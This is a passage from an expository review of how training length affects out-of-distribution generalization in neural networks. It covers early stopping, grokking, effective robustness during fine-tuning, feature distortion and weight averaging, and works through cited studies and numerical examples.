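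Success on ID tasks also rose with longer training, so a developer who ran each checkpoint on those tasks would have seen that it helped. Only the loss gave a reason to stop. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact commands in the example solutions. An agent that opens the cabinet before the drawer may finish the task just as well as an example that opens the drawer first, but its loss will be higher. This may explain much of the disagreement between loss and success, although Ferraz and colleagues did not test it.

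Longer training also had risks. Success rates fell sharply at some late checkpoints, so a developer who takes the last checkpoint might get a bad one. Some of these drops may be noise, because the OOD test had only 61 tasks. A single task changes the score by 1.6 points, and a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±12.5 points. One unusually good or bad checkpoint is therefore weak evidence, while a rise over many checkpoints is more convincing.

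For their main comparison of methods, Ferraz and colleagues trained every model for 10 epochs on ALFWorld. With Ministral 3-8B, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning succeeded on 34.4% of the new kinds of task, while a version that had similar solved tasks in its prompt during both training and testing succeeded on 88.5%. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But it might be larger or smaller if each method used its best checkpoint, because OOD success in the longer runs often kept rising well beyond epoch 10.

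### When early stopping costs nothing or helps

Early stopping is less likely to hide OOD ability when ID and OOD accuracy rise and fall together, as they did for Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. As we saw, it also preserved the link between ID and OOD accuracy on satellite images with noisy labels, and it can prevent a late loss of robustness in adversarial training.

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared optimizers by training more than 20,000 models. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, usually did worse on OOD data than plain or momentum SGD (stochastic gradient descent), even at similar ID accuracy. Adaptive optimizers often learn faster, so training every model for the same number of epochs might have pushed the models trained with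 them further past their best point. The study therefore tested whether training length had biased the comparison.

To check whether training for a fixed number of epochs had affected their comparison, Naganuma and colleagues compared each run's last epoch with the checkpoint that early stopping would have picked. They used three image collections: PACS and Office-Home, where the style of the images changes, and VLCS, which combines several photograph datasets. With SGD, when further training lowered ID accuracy, it also lowered OOD accuracy, so early stopping prevented a loss. With Adam, early stopping made little difference. On VLCS, training past the early-stopping point was somewhat more likely to improve OOD accuracy with adaptive optimizers than with SGD, but the results varied widely. They concluded that the fixed number of epochs had not seriously affected their comparison.

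ColoredMNIST, the digit dataset where the link between colour and label reverses in the OOD data, gave the opposite result. With Adam, training past the early-stopping point lowered ID accuracy but raised OOD accuracy. This makes sense if the model came to rely less on colour, which helps predict the label in the ID data but is misleading in the OOD data. With SGD, further training made no difference.

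Naganuma and colleagues also measured how much OOD accuracy depends on selecting models with ID or OOD data. The table gives the average OOD accuracy of the top ten models under each selection method. TerraIncognita consists of photographs from wildlife cameras in different places.

| Dataset | Momentum SGD, chosen by ID data | Momentum SGD, chosen by OOD data | Adam, chosen by ID data | Adam, chosen by OOD data |
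|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.6% | 86.9% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| VLCS | 98.2% | 98.7% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Office-Home | 62.7% | 63.5% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.7% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 48.8% |
| ColoredMNIST | 10.0% | 29.8% | 10.1% | 52.4% |

On the three datasets from the early-stopping test, choosing models by ID data instead of OOD data lowered OOD performance by at most about 2 points. The drop was 7 to 11 points on TerraIncognita and 20 to 42 on ColoredMNIST. These models also differ in settings such as the learning rate, so the drops don't come from stopping time alone. The figures for choosing by OOD data are also somewhat too high, because the same data was used to choose the models and to score them.

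A large gain in OOD accuracy doesn't always mean a model has learned the intended rule. ColoredMNIST has two classes, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The models with 10% accuracy were following colour almost completely. The Adam models chosen using OOD data averaged 52.4%, which suggests that most of them had largely stopped following colour without learning to use the digits' shapes reliably. The best Adam model reached 73.9%, but finding it required labelled OOD data.

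## What does grokking do to out-of-distribution error?

In grokking, a network fits its training data quickly but takes far longer, sometimes about a thousand times as many steps, to do well on new data. Even then, it may do well only on in-distribution data, or it may learn to do well on out-of-distribution data and later lose that ability.

### The original finding

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where the only numbers are 0 to 96 and counting returns to 0 after 96. For instance, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 51 × 2 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it initially had no information about their order, such as that 52 comes after 51. The network trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 equations,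 and the other half served as held-out data.

Training accuracy was close to 100% before step 1,000. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Held-out loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before falling again, so early stopping based on that loss would have ended the run long before the network learned to divide.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of a table of permutations (ways of reordering five objects), the networks needed 40% to 50% more steps for each percentage point of the table removed from the set. At that rate, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of the table would multiply the training time by five to eight. With much more data, held-out accuracy rose soon after training accuracy. For one complicated polynomial, the networks only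 memorized the training equations, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Two different delays

The held-out equations came from the same table as the training equations, so they were ID data. The 2022 experiment therefore shows a delay between fitting the training data and doing well on ID test data. In structural grokking, the delay is between high ID accuracy and high OOD accuracy. A run can have both delays, either one, or neither.

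A developer can detect the delay before ID accuracy rises by checking an ID test set, on which the network still does badly. Comparing two methods at equal ID accuracy also keeps us from mistaking a network that has only memorized its training data for one that has learned the rule. Neither precaution helps with the delay between ID and OOD accuracy, because ID accuracy may already be 100%, as it was on COGS.

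### How a general solution replaces a memorized one

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied what happens inside networks as they grok. They created 2,000 fictional entities and 40,000 single facts about them, such as "Ana's employer is Orbis" and "Orbis's home city is Lyon". They trained networks on these and on two-step facts that follow from them, such as "the home city of Ana's employer is Lyon". The ID test used two-step facts that were not in the training data but were built from single facts that also appeared in other two-step training examples.

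The networks had learned over 99% of the training facts by about step 14,000, when their ID accuracy had never exceeded 9.2%. It approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. The proposed mechanism is as follows:

1. The network memorizes the two-step facts separately. It links Ana and the question directly to Lyon, without using what it knows about Orbis.
2. Once nearly all the training answers are right, mistakes have little further effect on the weights. Weight decay still shrinks every weight a little at each step.
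3. A general solution begins to form. The lower layers look up Ana's employer, and the upper layers look up that employer's city. This gives the same training answers while storing far fewer facts, so it can work with smaller weights, and weight decay favours it.
4. The network gradually comes to rely on the general solution. ID accuracy rises because the two lookups also work for pairs of facts that never appeared together in training.

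We can estimate how much less the general solution stores than memorization by counting facts. In the main experiment, the training data contained 7.2 two-step facts for every single fact used to build them, so memorizing everything means storing about 314,000 facts. The general solution stores at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 facts. If the ratio rises to 18, memorizing requires 724,000 facts, but the general solution's maximum stays at 80,000.

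A higher ratio should therefore shorten the delay, and it did. At a ratio of 18, ID accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay. Measurements inside the networks showed that the second lookup grew stronger as ID accuracy rose.

Grokking does not require weight decay, however. Power and colleagues used none in the million-step division run, although they found that weight decay greatly reduced the data needed for the permutation table. Wang and colleagues suggest that gradient-based training may itself be somewhat biased toward simpler solutions.

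### What theory proves about the delay

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) give what they describe as the first complete proof that a model can fit its training data early but do badly on new data for a long time before eventually doing well on it. They study ridge regression trained by gradient descent, with more weights than training examples. Their model starts with random weights, unlike our earlier linear model, which started with every weight at zero.

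In the simplest case, the correct output is always zero. The training sample does not vary in some directions, so it provides no information about the random starting weights there, and only weight decay can remove them. With step size η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies such a weight by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps it has shrunk to about e^(−ηλt) of its starting value. The error it causes on new data is proportional to its square and falls to 1% of its starting value at

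t = ln(100) / (2ηλ)

With η = 0.1, this takes about 23,000 steps if λ = 0.001 and about 230,000 if λ = 0.0001. The training error falls at a rate that depends mainly on the data, so it can be close to zero long before then. The paper proves more generally that a small enough weight decay can make the delay as long as we like, and in its experiments with small neural networks, the delay depended on weight decay in a similar way.

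Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can also occur without weight decay. Their examples belong to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example has a core feature, equal to the label times a small number ε, and many nuisance features, which are pure noise. Some nuisance features happen to correlate with the labels in the training sample, and the model quickly uses them to fit those labels. It learns the core feature slowly because the signal is weak. If θ is the core feature's contribution to the output and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of nuisance weights, ID test accuracy is

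Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where Φ converts a value on the probit scale back into an accuracy. As θ approaches 1, the nuisance weights shrink and accuracy rises.

The proofs concern ID data, but we can use the same model to see how a delay between ID and OOD accuracy might arise. Suppose the nuisance features have s times the standard deviation in the OOD data. OOD accuracy is then Φ(θ / (s‖w‖)). In one of the paper's settings, with 400 training examples, 360 nuisance features and no weight decay, ‖w‖ is about 3(1 − θ) during the slow phase. We calculated the following accuracies for s = 3:

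| Contribution of the core feature (θ) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.83 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.90 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 100.0% | 98% |

Between the last two rows, OOD accuracy rises by 14 points and ID accuracy by only about 0.1. The ratio θ/(1 − θ) grows exponentially at a rate of 2εq, where q is the share of the variation in the training labels that the nuisance features cannot fit, about 0.1 here. OOD accuracy therefore reaches any level above 50% later than ID accuracy does, by

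ln(s) / (2εq)

For s = 3 and ε = 0.01, the delay is about 550 units of training time, where time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Halving the strength of the core feature doubles the delay.

Too much weight decay can prevent grokking. With ε = 0.01, Gning and Dohmatob's model never reached 95% ID accuracy when weight decay was 0.001, but it did with weaker weight decay or none. If two methods use different weight decay, comparing them after the same number of training steps can therefore mean comparing a model that has grokked with one that needs more training or will never grok.

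### OOD accuracy can arrive late

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term structural grokking. In one of its tasks, a network turns statements into questions. To turn "The dog has barked" into "Has the dog barked?", the network could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that has barked is asleep", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Is the dog that has barked asleep?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that barked is asleep?" The training sentences fitted both rules, so only the OOD test sentences could show which one the network had learned.

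The second task was to make a verb agree with its subject, and the third was to close nested brackets in new arrangements. Murty and colleagues trained Transformers with 2 to 10 layers, using ten random seeds for each depth, for 300,000 steps on the language tasks and 400,000 on the brackets. With the best depth, average OOD accuracy on question formation rose from under 40% when early stopping on ID data would have ended training to just under 90% at the end. On verb agreement, it rose from under 50% to just under 80%.

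Petty and Frank in 2021 and Mueller and colleagues in 2022 reported OOD accuracies below 20% on such tests and concluded that ordinary Transformers fail them. Both groups stopped training when ID validation performance stopped improving. Their networks had either one to three layers or twelve. Murty and colleagues found that very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never generalized, however long they trained. Early stopping was therefore only part of the problem, and a twelve-layer network might have failed even with 300,000 steps.

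Choosing the best depth by its OOD results makes the averages somewhat optimistic, and some seeds never generalized well even at that depth. But a developer may be able to identify a good depth without OOD data. Murty and colleagues used only training sentences to measure how closely a network's internal computation follows a tree of nested phrases. This score was highest at the depth that generalized best. Earlier work had linked weight size and attention sparsity to grokking or to learning sentence structure, but both increased at every depth, and neither was a guide to which depth generalized best.

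### OOD accuracy may never arrive

Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of their single facts for an OOD test. The networks learned these facts individually, but their training included no two-step facts that used them. Accuracy on two-step questions about them was still zero after 2 million training steps, nearly three times as long as ID accuracy took to approach 100%.

The general solution explains this failure. The upper layers perform the second lookup, so they need their own copy of any fact used there. The network learns this copy only if the fact appears as the second step of a training example. If "Orbis's home city is Lyon" appears only by itself, the network stores it in the lower layers, and the upper layers can't retrieve it to answer a question about the home city of Ana's employer. More training doesn't help, because the missing copy would not improve any training answer.

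A comparison task gave the opposite result. The networks learned the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to determine which of two entities had the higher value or whether the values were equal. They again generalized only long after fitting the training data, but this time they also succeeded on entities' attributes that had never appeared in a training comparison. The lower layers stored all the single facts and could retrieve both values in parallel, so the networks did not need a second copy of the facts.

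Changing the architecture can let a model eventually answer OOD questions that it would otherwise never learn to answer. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer on a similar composition task. Its layers shared the same weights, so a fact stored once was available at every layer. The model fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the correct intermediate entity (Orbis in our example) for OOD questions, but OOD performance stabilized only after about 1 million steps.

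With added two-step training examples that paired the OOD facts with ID facts, the network needed only 300,000 steps to reach a similar solution. The added examples made the test easier, because the network had already seen the OOD facts in two-step questions. This is also another case in which networks trained for the same number of steps would have been at different stages of training.

### Does a grokked solution transfer to new facts?

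He, Zhang and colleagues then taught their networks 2,000 new single facts, while continuing to train them on 8,000 old ones and the two-step facts that followed from the old ones. If a question used a new fact in the first step, the grokked network could often answer as soon as it had learned that fact. If the new fact came second, the network usually found the correct intermediate entity but failed to complete the answer. To answer these questions, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. So even after generalizing OOD, the network had not learned a rule that it could apply to any fact.

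Some networks with high OOD accuracy transferred even less. In one experiment, the extra training examples used the OOD facts only in the second step. OOD accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the networks did not find the intermediate entity on the way to the answer. They memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. They scored about as well on the original OOD questions as the networks that had learned the two lookups, so those questions could not distinguish the two groups.

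The work covers only Transformers with shared weights. The training runs were also too long to test many kinds of extra training examples, so we don't know how often a late rise in accuracy occurs without the expected internal solution.

### OOD accuracy can arrive and disappear

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained Transformers on tasks of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. Each pair a and b defines one of 841 tasks. A prompt contains up to 32 examples with the same a and b, and the network must work out the rule from earlier examples to predict later answers. The OOD tests used values of a and b absent from training.

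With 256 training tasks, a six-layer network's OOD accuracy rose and then fell over 200,000 training steps, probably because two solutions competed. One memorizes the training tasks and recognizes which of them is in the prompt, while the other, more general solution works out a and b from the examples. In most grokking experiments, the general solution eventually replaces the memorized one, but this network was large enough to memorize all 256 tasks, and the memorized solution dominated by the end of training. With many more training tasks, the general solution dominated.

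Four-layer and two-layer networks showed no such rise and fall. With 256 tasks, the four-layer network could still solve OOD tasks at the end of training, while the two-layer one failed on them. The ranking of depths therefore depends on the checkpoint. When He, Doshi and colleagues used early stopping, OOD performance generally improved with depth, but at the end of training with 256 tasks, the four-layer network did better than the six-layer one. Someone who saw only the final checkpoints might conclude that the six-layer network couldn't learn to solve new tasks, although it had done so earlier in the same run.

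ID accuracy would probably not have helped to decide when to stop training. As the number of training tasks increased, networks that gained OOD ability also became less accurate on their training tasks. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those tasks might therefore favour the memorized solution.

### Can distribution shift cause grokking?

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, argue that grokking results from a difference between the training and test distributions. They created artificial classes, each with several subclasses, and used fewer training examples from some subclasses while keeping the test set balanced. For example, a training set of 2,000 might contain 84 examples from each rare subclass and 416 from each common one. Test performance then rose long after the networks had fitted the training data. This late improvement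 did not occur when they removed the rare subclasses entirely. They also report grokking on handwritten digits after changing how often different styles of each digit appeared in training.

This resembles what Tu and colleagues found with MNLI, where BERT learned from rare counterexamples late in training and could not learn the pattern without them. In both cases, the training data contain a weak signal about the OOD data, and the network learns to use it only after long training. Wang and colleagues' composition task has no such signal for the second lookup, and more training did not help.

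But grokking doesn't require a deliberate shift. Power and colleagues split their tables at random, and the delay was still very long. Carvalho and colleagues reply that a small random sample also differs from the test data by chance. That is true, but if chance differences count as distribution shift, almost any small training set has one, so shift can't explain why one such set leads to grokking and another does not. OOD accuracy also doesn't always depend on a few informative examples. Murty and colleagues trained networks on sentences that fitted both rules equally well, yet many of the networks eventually adopted the rule that worked on the OOD sentences.

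### Grokking outside small artificial tasks

*Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker than on arithmetic tables. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that these results relied on greatly enlarged starting weights. They argue that grokking is mostly limited to small algorithmic datasets, becomes less extreme as datasets grow, and is not a practical concern for developers of the most capable models.

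Jeffares and van der Schaar's criticism applies mainly to the delay between training accuracy and ID accuracy. They accept that OOD performance can keep improving after ordinary validation performance has levelled off, and they cite structural grokking as an example. BERT's late gains on HANS are another example, although that delay was much shorter than a million steps.

Grokking is harder to look for in language-model pre-training, because the model sees most text only about once and the training data are not split into examples of a particular task. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They classed a training passage as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. They matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge.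 Benchmark performance improved some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model learned later. They found no single point in training when the whole model generalized.

These results suggest grokking but do not clearly show it. The model could have a low loss on the passages because of its general ability, without having memorized them, and the benchmark questions are not held-out examples from the same distribution as the passages. The analysis also focused on questions that the model eventually answered consistently, which makes finding an improvement more likely. Ten checkpoints give only a rough estimate of when the improvement happened.

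*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it on the benchmarks, so the delay may not come from pre-training alone. Muckatira and colleagues instead trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences to nearly identical incorrect ones. They split the test items by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text.

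Six of the benchmark's 67 grammar datasets met the requirements, which included being neither too easy nor too hard for a 2,000-step run. In five of the six, the models typically reached 80% accuracy on phrases from the training text 100 to 900 steps before they did on other phrases. Randomly dividing the same items into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays.

However, phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which a model may learn to use correctly sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. The random divisions do not control for this. The unseen phrases are also not truly OOD, since the training text contains many other examples of the same grammar. Muckatira and colleagues therefore provide some evidence of a short delay between learning familiar and unfamiliar phrases, but neither study of pre-training shows that OOD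 ability appears long after ID performance has levelled off.

### What one checkpoint can show

A high OOD score shows that this network, trained on these data, can do the task, but a low score doesn't rule out that the method can produce that ability. A network with high ID accuracy and low OOD accuracy could be a question-formation network that will improve, an ordinary Transformer that will never combine the facts, or a six-layer arithmetic network that has lost an ability.

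Earlier checkpoints can show that a network has lost accuracy, but even a long period without improvement cannot rule out a later gain. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run at step 50,000, they would have seen almost no progress on the held-out equations since the network fitted its training data. Wang and colleagues' network still failed after 2 million steps, and this negative result is more convincing because they also identified a copy of the facts that the network lacked. Sharing weights between layers made that copy unnecessary and allowed later networks to succeed.

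## When does further training make out-of-distribution performance worse?

Further training can lower OOD accuracy, or it can lower effective robustness while OOD accuracy keeps rising. Ordinary overfitting is a separate case in which ID accuracy also falls. The table gives invented examples of all three, starting from the same checkpoint. The expected OOD accuracies come from a real baseline that Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fitted to accuracies on CIFAR-10 (ID) and its remade test set, CIFAR-10.1 (OOD): logit(OOD) = 0.83 × logit(ID) − 0.47.

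| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 90% | 83% | 79.5% | +3.5 points |
| Later, only effective robustness has fallen | 95% | 88% | 87.8% | +0.2 points |
| Later, OOD accuracy has fallen | 92% | 80% | 82.6% | −2.6 points |
| Later, ordinary overfitting | 88% | 80% | 76.6% | +3.4 points |

If only effective robustness has fallen, the later checkpoint is still the better one to deploy, because it is more accurate on both ID and shifted data. With ordinary overfitting, early stopping on ID data prevents the problem. The third row is the only case in which a developer who relies on ID validation scores would choose the checkpoint that does worse on shifted data.

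### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch of fine-tuning. Most of their models were BiT networks, large ResNets that Google had pre-trained on ImageNet, on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, or on JFT, its internal collection of 300 million images. They also used six older networks pre-trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50. They fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and compared them with networks of the same designs trained from random weights.

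The pre-trained models' effective robustness began near zero, rose well above it in the middle of fine-tuning, and then fell back towards it. Networks trained from scratch stayed close to the baseline throughout, like Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 checkpoints. A pre-trained model can leave the baseline during fine-tuning and return to it by the end, which helps to explain why Miller and colleagues found fine-tuned ImageNet models on the same line as other models.

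ID and OOD accuracy both rose while effective robustness disappeared, as in the second row of our table. Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would therefore have produced a model with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on the shifted images.

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one large JFT model on ImageNet and tested it on three OOD sets. By the end of fine-tuning, the model had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, where accuracy levelled off at around 60%. They could not explain the difference.

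More pre-training data generally raised the peak. For models pre-trained on random fractions of JFT, the peak rose with the number of images up to about 32 million and then levelled off, possibly because every model had the same number of pre-training steps and so could not make full use of the larger sets. Pre-training on JFT usually gave a higher peak than pre-training on ImageNet. Adding a round of training on ordinary ImageNet between pre-training on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about 1 point. Larger networks also tended to have higher peaks, although the smallest BiT model pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet was an exception to the trends for both data and network size.

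At the peak, the models also made unusual mistakes. Every model in the ImageNet comparison group misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT model at its peak classified 237 of these images correctly, about 10%, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in those 237. By the end of fine-tuning, its mistakes were much more like those of other models. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the baseline, in which accuracies follow a line because models make similar mistakes.

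### How much of the peak is real?

Part of the rise and fall in effective robustness comes from how it is calculated. On the CIFAR-10 baseline, an ordinary model with 75% ID accuracy loses 14.2 points of accuracy under the shift, while one with 98% loses 3.9. If a model always avoided 30% of the ordinary model's drop at the same ID accuracy, its effective robustness would be 3.5 points at 50% ID accuracy, 4.3 at 75% and 1.2 at 98%. Its effective robustness would rise and then fall even though its relative advantage stayed the same.

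Andreassen and colleagues therefore also calculated effective robustness as a share of the normal loss. This share mostly declined from the start of fine-tuning, with no peak in the middle. Pre-trained models did lose some of their advantage, then, but there is no particular reason to stop fine-tuning at the point of highest effective robustness.

The curved baseline can make even guessing look robust. Suppose a classifier uses an ordinary model with 95% ID accuracy for a random half of the CIFAR-10 images and guesses on the rest. It would score 52.5% on ID data and 48.9% on the shifted images, where the baseline predicts 40.4%. Its effective robustness would be 8.5 points, even though it would be too inaccurate to be useful.

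Shi and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar ID data may apply here too. Fine-tuning makes ImageNet more familiar, so part of the decline could be the loss of a false advantage. Andreassen and colleagues did not use a second ID test set, so they can't rule this out.

### Remedies that failed in 2021

Andreassen and colleagues found that reducing how much a model forgot from pre-training did not preserve its effective robustness. They tested whether forgetting causes the loss by fine-tuning a ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, a technique called replay, accuracy fell only to 63%. But effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still disappeared, even with 100 batches of ImageNet images for every batch from CIFAR-10.

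They then kept the pre-trained output layer instead of starting with a random one, by matching each CIFAR-10 class to similar ImageNet classes. This did not help either, with or without replay. A penalty for moving the output layer's weights away from their pre-trained values also did not help, and a strong penalty prevented the model from reaching high ID accuracy.

The last remedy selected training images by difficulty. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness but lowered ID accuracy. Starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones restored high ID accuracy but eliminated the gain in effective robustness.

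### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation for poor OOD accuracy after fine-tuning. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and leaves the pre-trained features fixed. Across ten datasets with distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was on average about 2 points more accurate on ID data but 7 points less accurate on OOD data.

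We can see how this happens in a network with one feature and two inputs:

output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ define the feature, and v is the last layer. Suppose pre-training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the correct answer in the new task is x₁ + x₂. The feature then already equals the correct answer, so fine-tuning only needs to set v to 1. But developers usually start fine-tuning with a random last layer, so suppose v starts at 2. Suppose also that x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data.

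1. The outputs are twice as large as they should be, so gradient descent reduces both v and b₁.
2. It stops when v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps, this happens at v = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55, and the model fits the fine-tuning data perfectly.
3. The data contain no information about x₂, so b₂ is still 1. The two halves of the feature no longer match.
4. On OOD data where x₂ varies, the model multiplies x₂ by 1.82 instead of 1. If x₂ has a variance of 1, the squared error is 0.67.

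Linear probing would have changed only v, bringing it to 1 and the OOD error to zero. Kumar and colleagues propose linear probing first, then fine-tuning the whole network. The last layer then already fits the features when fine-tuning begins, so little error (none in our example) remains to distort them. On the ten datasets, this two-step method outperformed full fine-tuning by an average of about 1 point on ID data and 10 points on OOD data.

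Late checkpoints can have lower OOD error than early ones despite distortion. In the example, full fine-tuning reduces OOD error from 1 to 0.67, while linear probing would have reduced it to 0. OOD performance can fall further when the model can already do the task before fine-tuning.

Distortion also can't explain everything that Andreassen and colleagues observed. They trained only the last layer of their pre-trained BiT models, so the features never changed, yet effective robustness on ImageNetV2 still vanished. For the six older networks, full fine-tuning and last-layer training on CIFAR-10 gave about the same effective robustness. Kumar and colleagues' remedy is therefore a good way to raise OOD accuracy when the features are good and the shift is large, but there is no reason to expect it to keep a model above the baseline on every shift.

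A newer experiment suggests that the quality of pre-trained features determines how much fine-tuning changes them. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small Transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two cities. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two groups.

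The models' highest OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and most models had high ID accuracy whether or not they generalized. Models whose weights changed least during fine-tuning tended to do better on OOD data, with a correlation of −0.40. A model with good features may need fewer changes, so this correlation does not show that large changes cause poor generalization. Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate the internal features of a good one, before and during fine-tuning. The two models' OOD accuracy rose to 27% and 28%, while imitating the good model's outputs left it at about 7%.

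### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

A method that Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, kept much of the robustness that earlier remedies had lost. The method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a model as usual and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

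With α = 0 we get the original model, and with α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues applied this to CLIP, which can classify ImageNet photographs before any fine-tuning. For one of the largest CLIP models, the approximate results were as follows, with OOD accuracy averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
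|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76% | 73% |
| After fine-tuning | 86% | 69% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 87% | 77% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by 10 points and lowered OOD accuracy by 4, so the loss was in OOD accuracy itself and not just in effective robustness. The averaged model was about 8 points more accurate than the fine-tuned one on OOD data. Since the two had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, this comparison hardly depends on a baseline, and the objection about unfamiliar ID data doesn't apply.

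Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from the original model and stays close enough that the weights in between also give accurate models. The average can combine general knowledge from pre-training with what the model learned about ImageNet. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks, by contrast, usually produces a useless model. The method adds no computation during fine-tuning or inference, and α = 0.5 worked well without being tuned on OOD data.

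WiSE-FT also makes a poor OOD score after fine-tuning harder to interpret. The fine-tuned CLIP model scored 69%, but averaging the weights would have raised this to 77% without further training. If developers average the weights for one method but not for another, the difference in scores may reflect the averaging more than the methods.

### When ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions

Wenzel and colleagues (2022) reported that they had never seen out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fall systematically as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found such cases and argued that studies can miss them because of how they usually select models.

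Their main experiment used Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with OOD images from a different hospital. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds, froze the features, and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. The results varied with the number of epochs but little with the last-layer seed. For nearly all of the ten networks, checkpoints with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Because the features were frozen, feature distortion can't be the cause here either.

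The differences in ID accuracy were small, and the pattern was hard to see for some networks. It became much clearer when Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies, and for some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then fell. The evidence is still narrower than the number of models (1,000) might imply, because they share ten sets of features and were tested on OOD data from only ten slides.

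A spurious cue can produce this rise and fall. The following example uses the same kind of data as the paper's theoretical analysis. The correct output y is the sum of a reliable input and random noise with variance 1. A second input, the cue, equals y plus an error with variance 0.25 in the ID data and 9 in the OOD data. The model predicts

reliable input + w × (cue − reliable input)

so w measures how much it relies on the cue. We calculated its squared error as w increases during training:

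| Reliance on the cue (w) | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | **0.90** |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | **0.20** | 5.80 |

Relying more on the cue lowers both ID and OOD error up to w = 0.1. Beyond that, ID error keeps falling but OOD error rises. Early stopping based on ID error would end training at w = 0.8, where OOD error is more than six times its minimum.

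Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets:

- On WildTime-arXiv, where models sort research abstracts by subject and the OOD abstracts come from a different period, the epochs with the best ID accuracy were clearly different from those with the best OOD accuracy.
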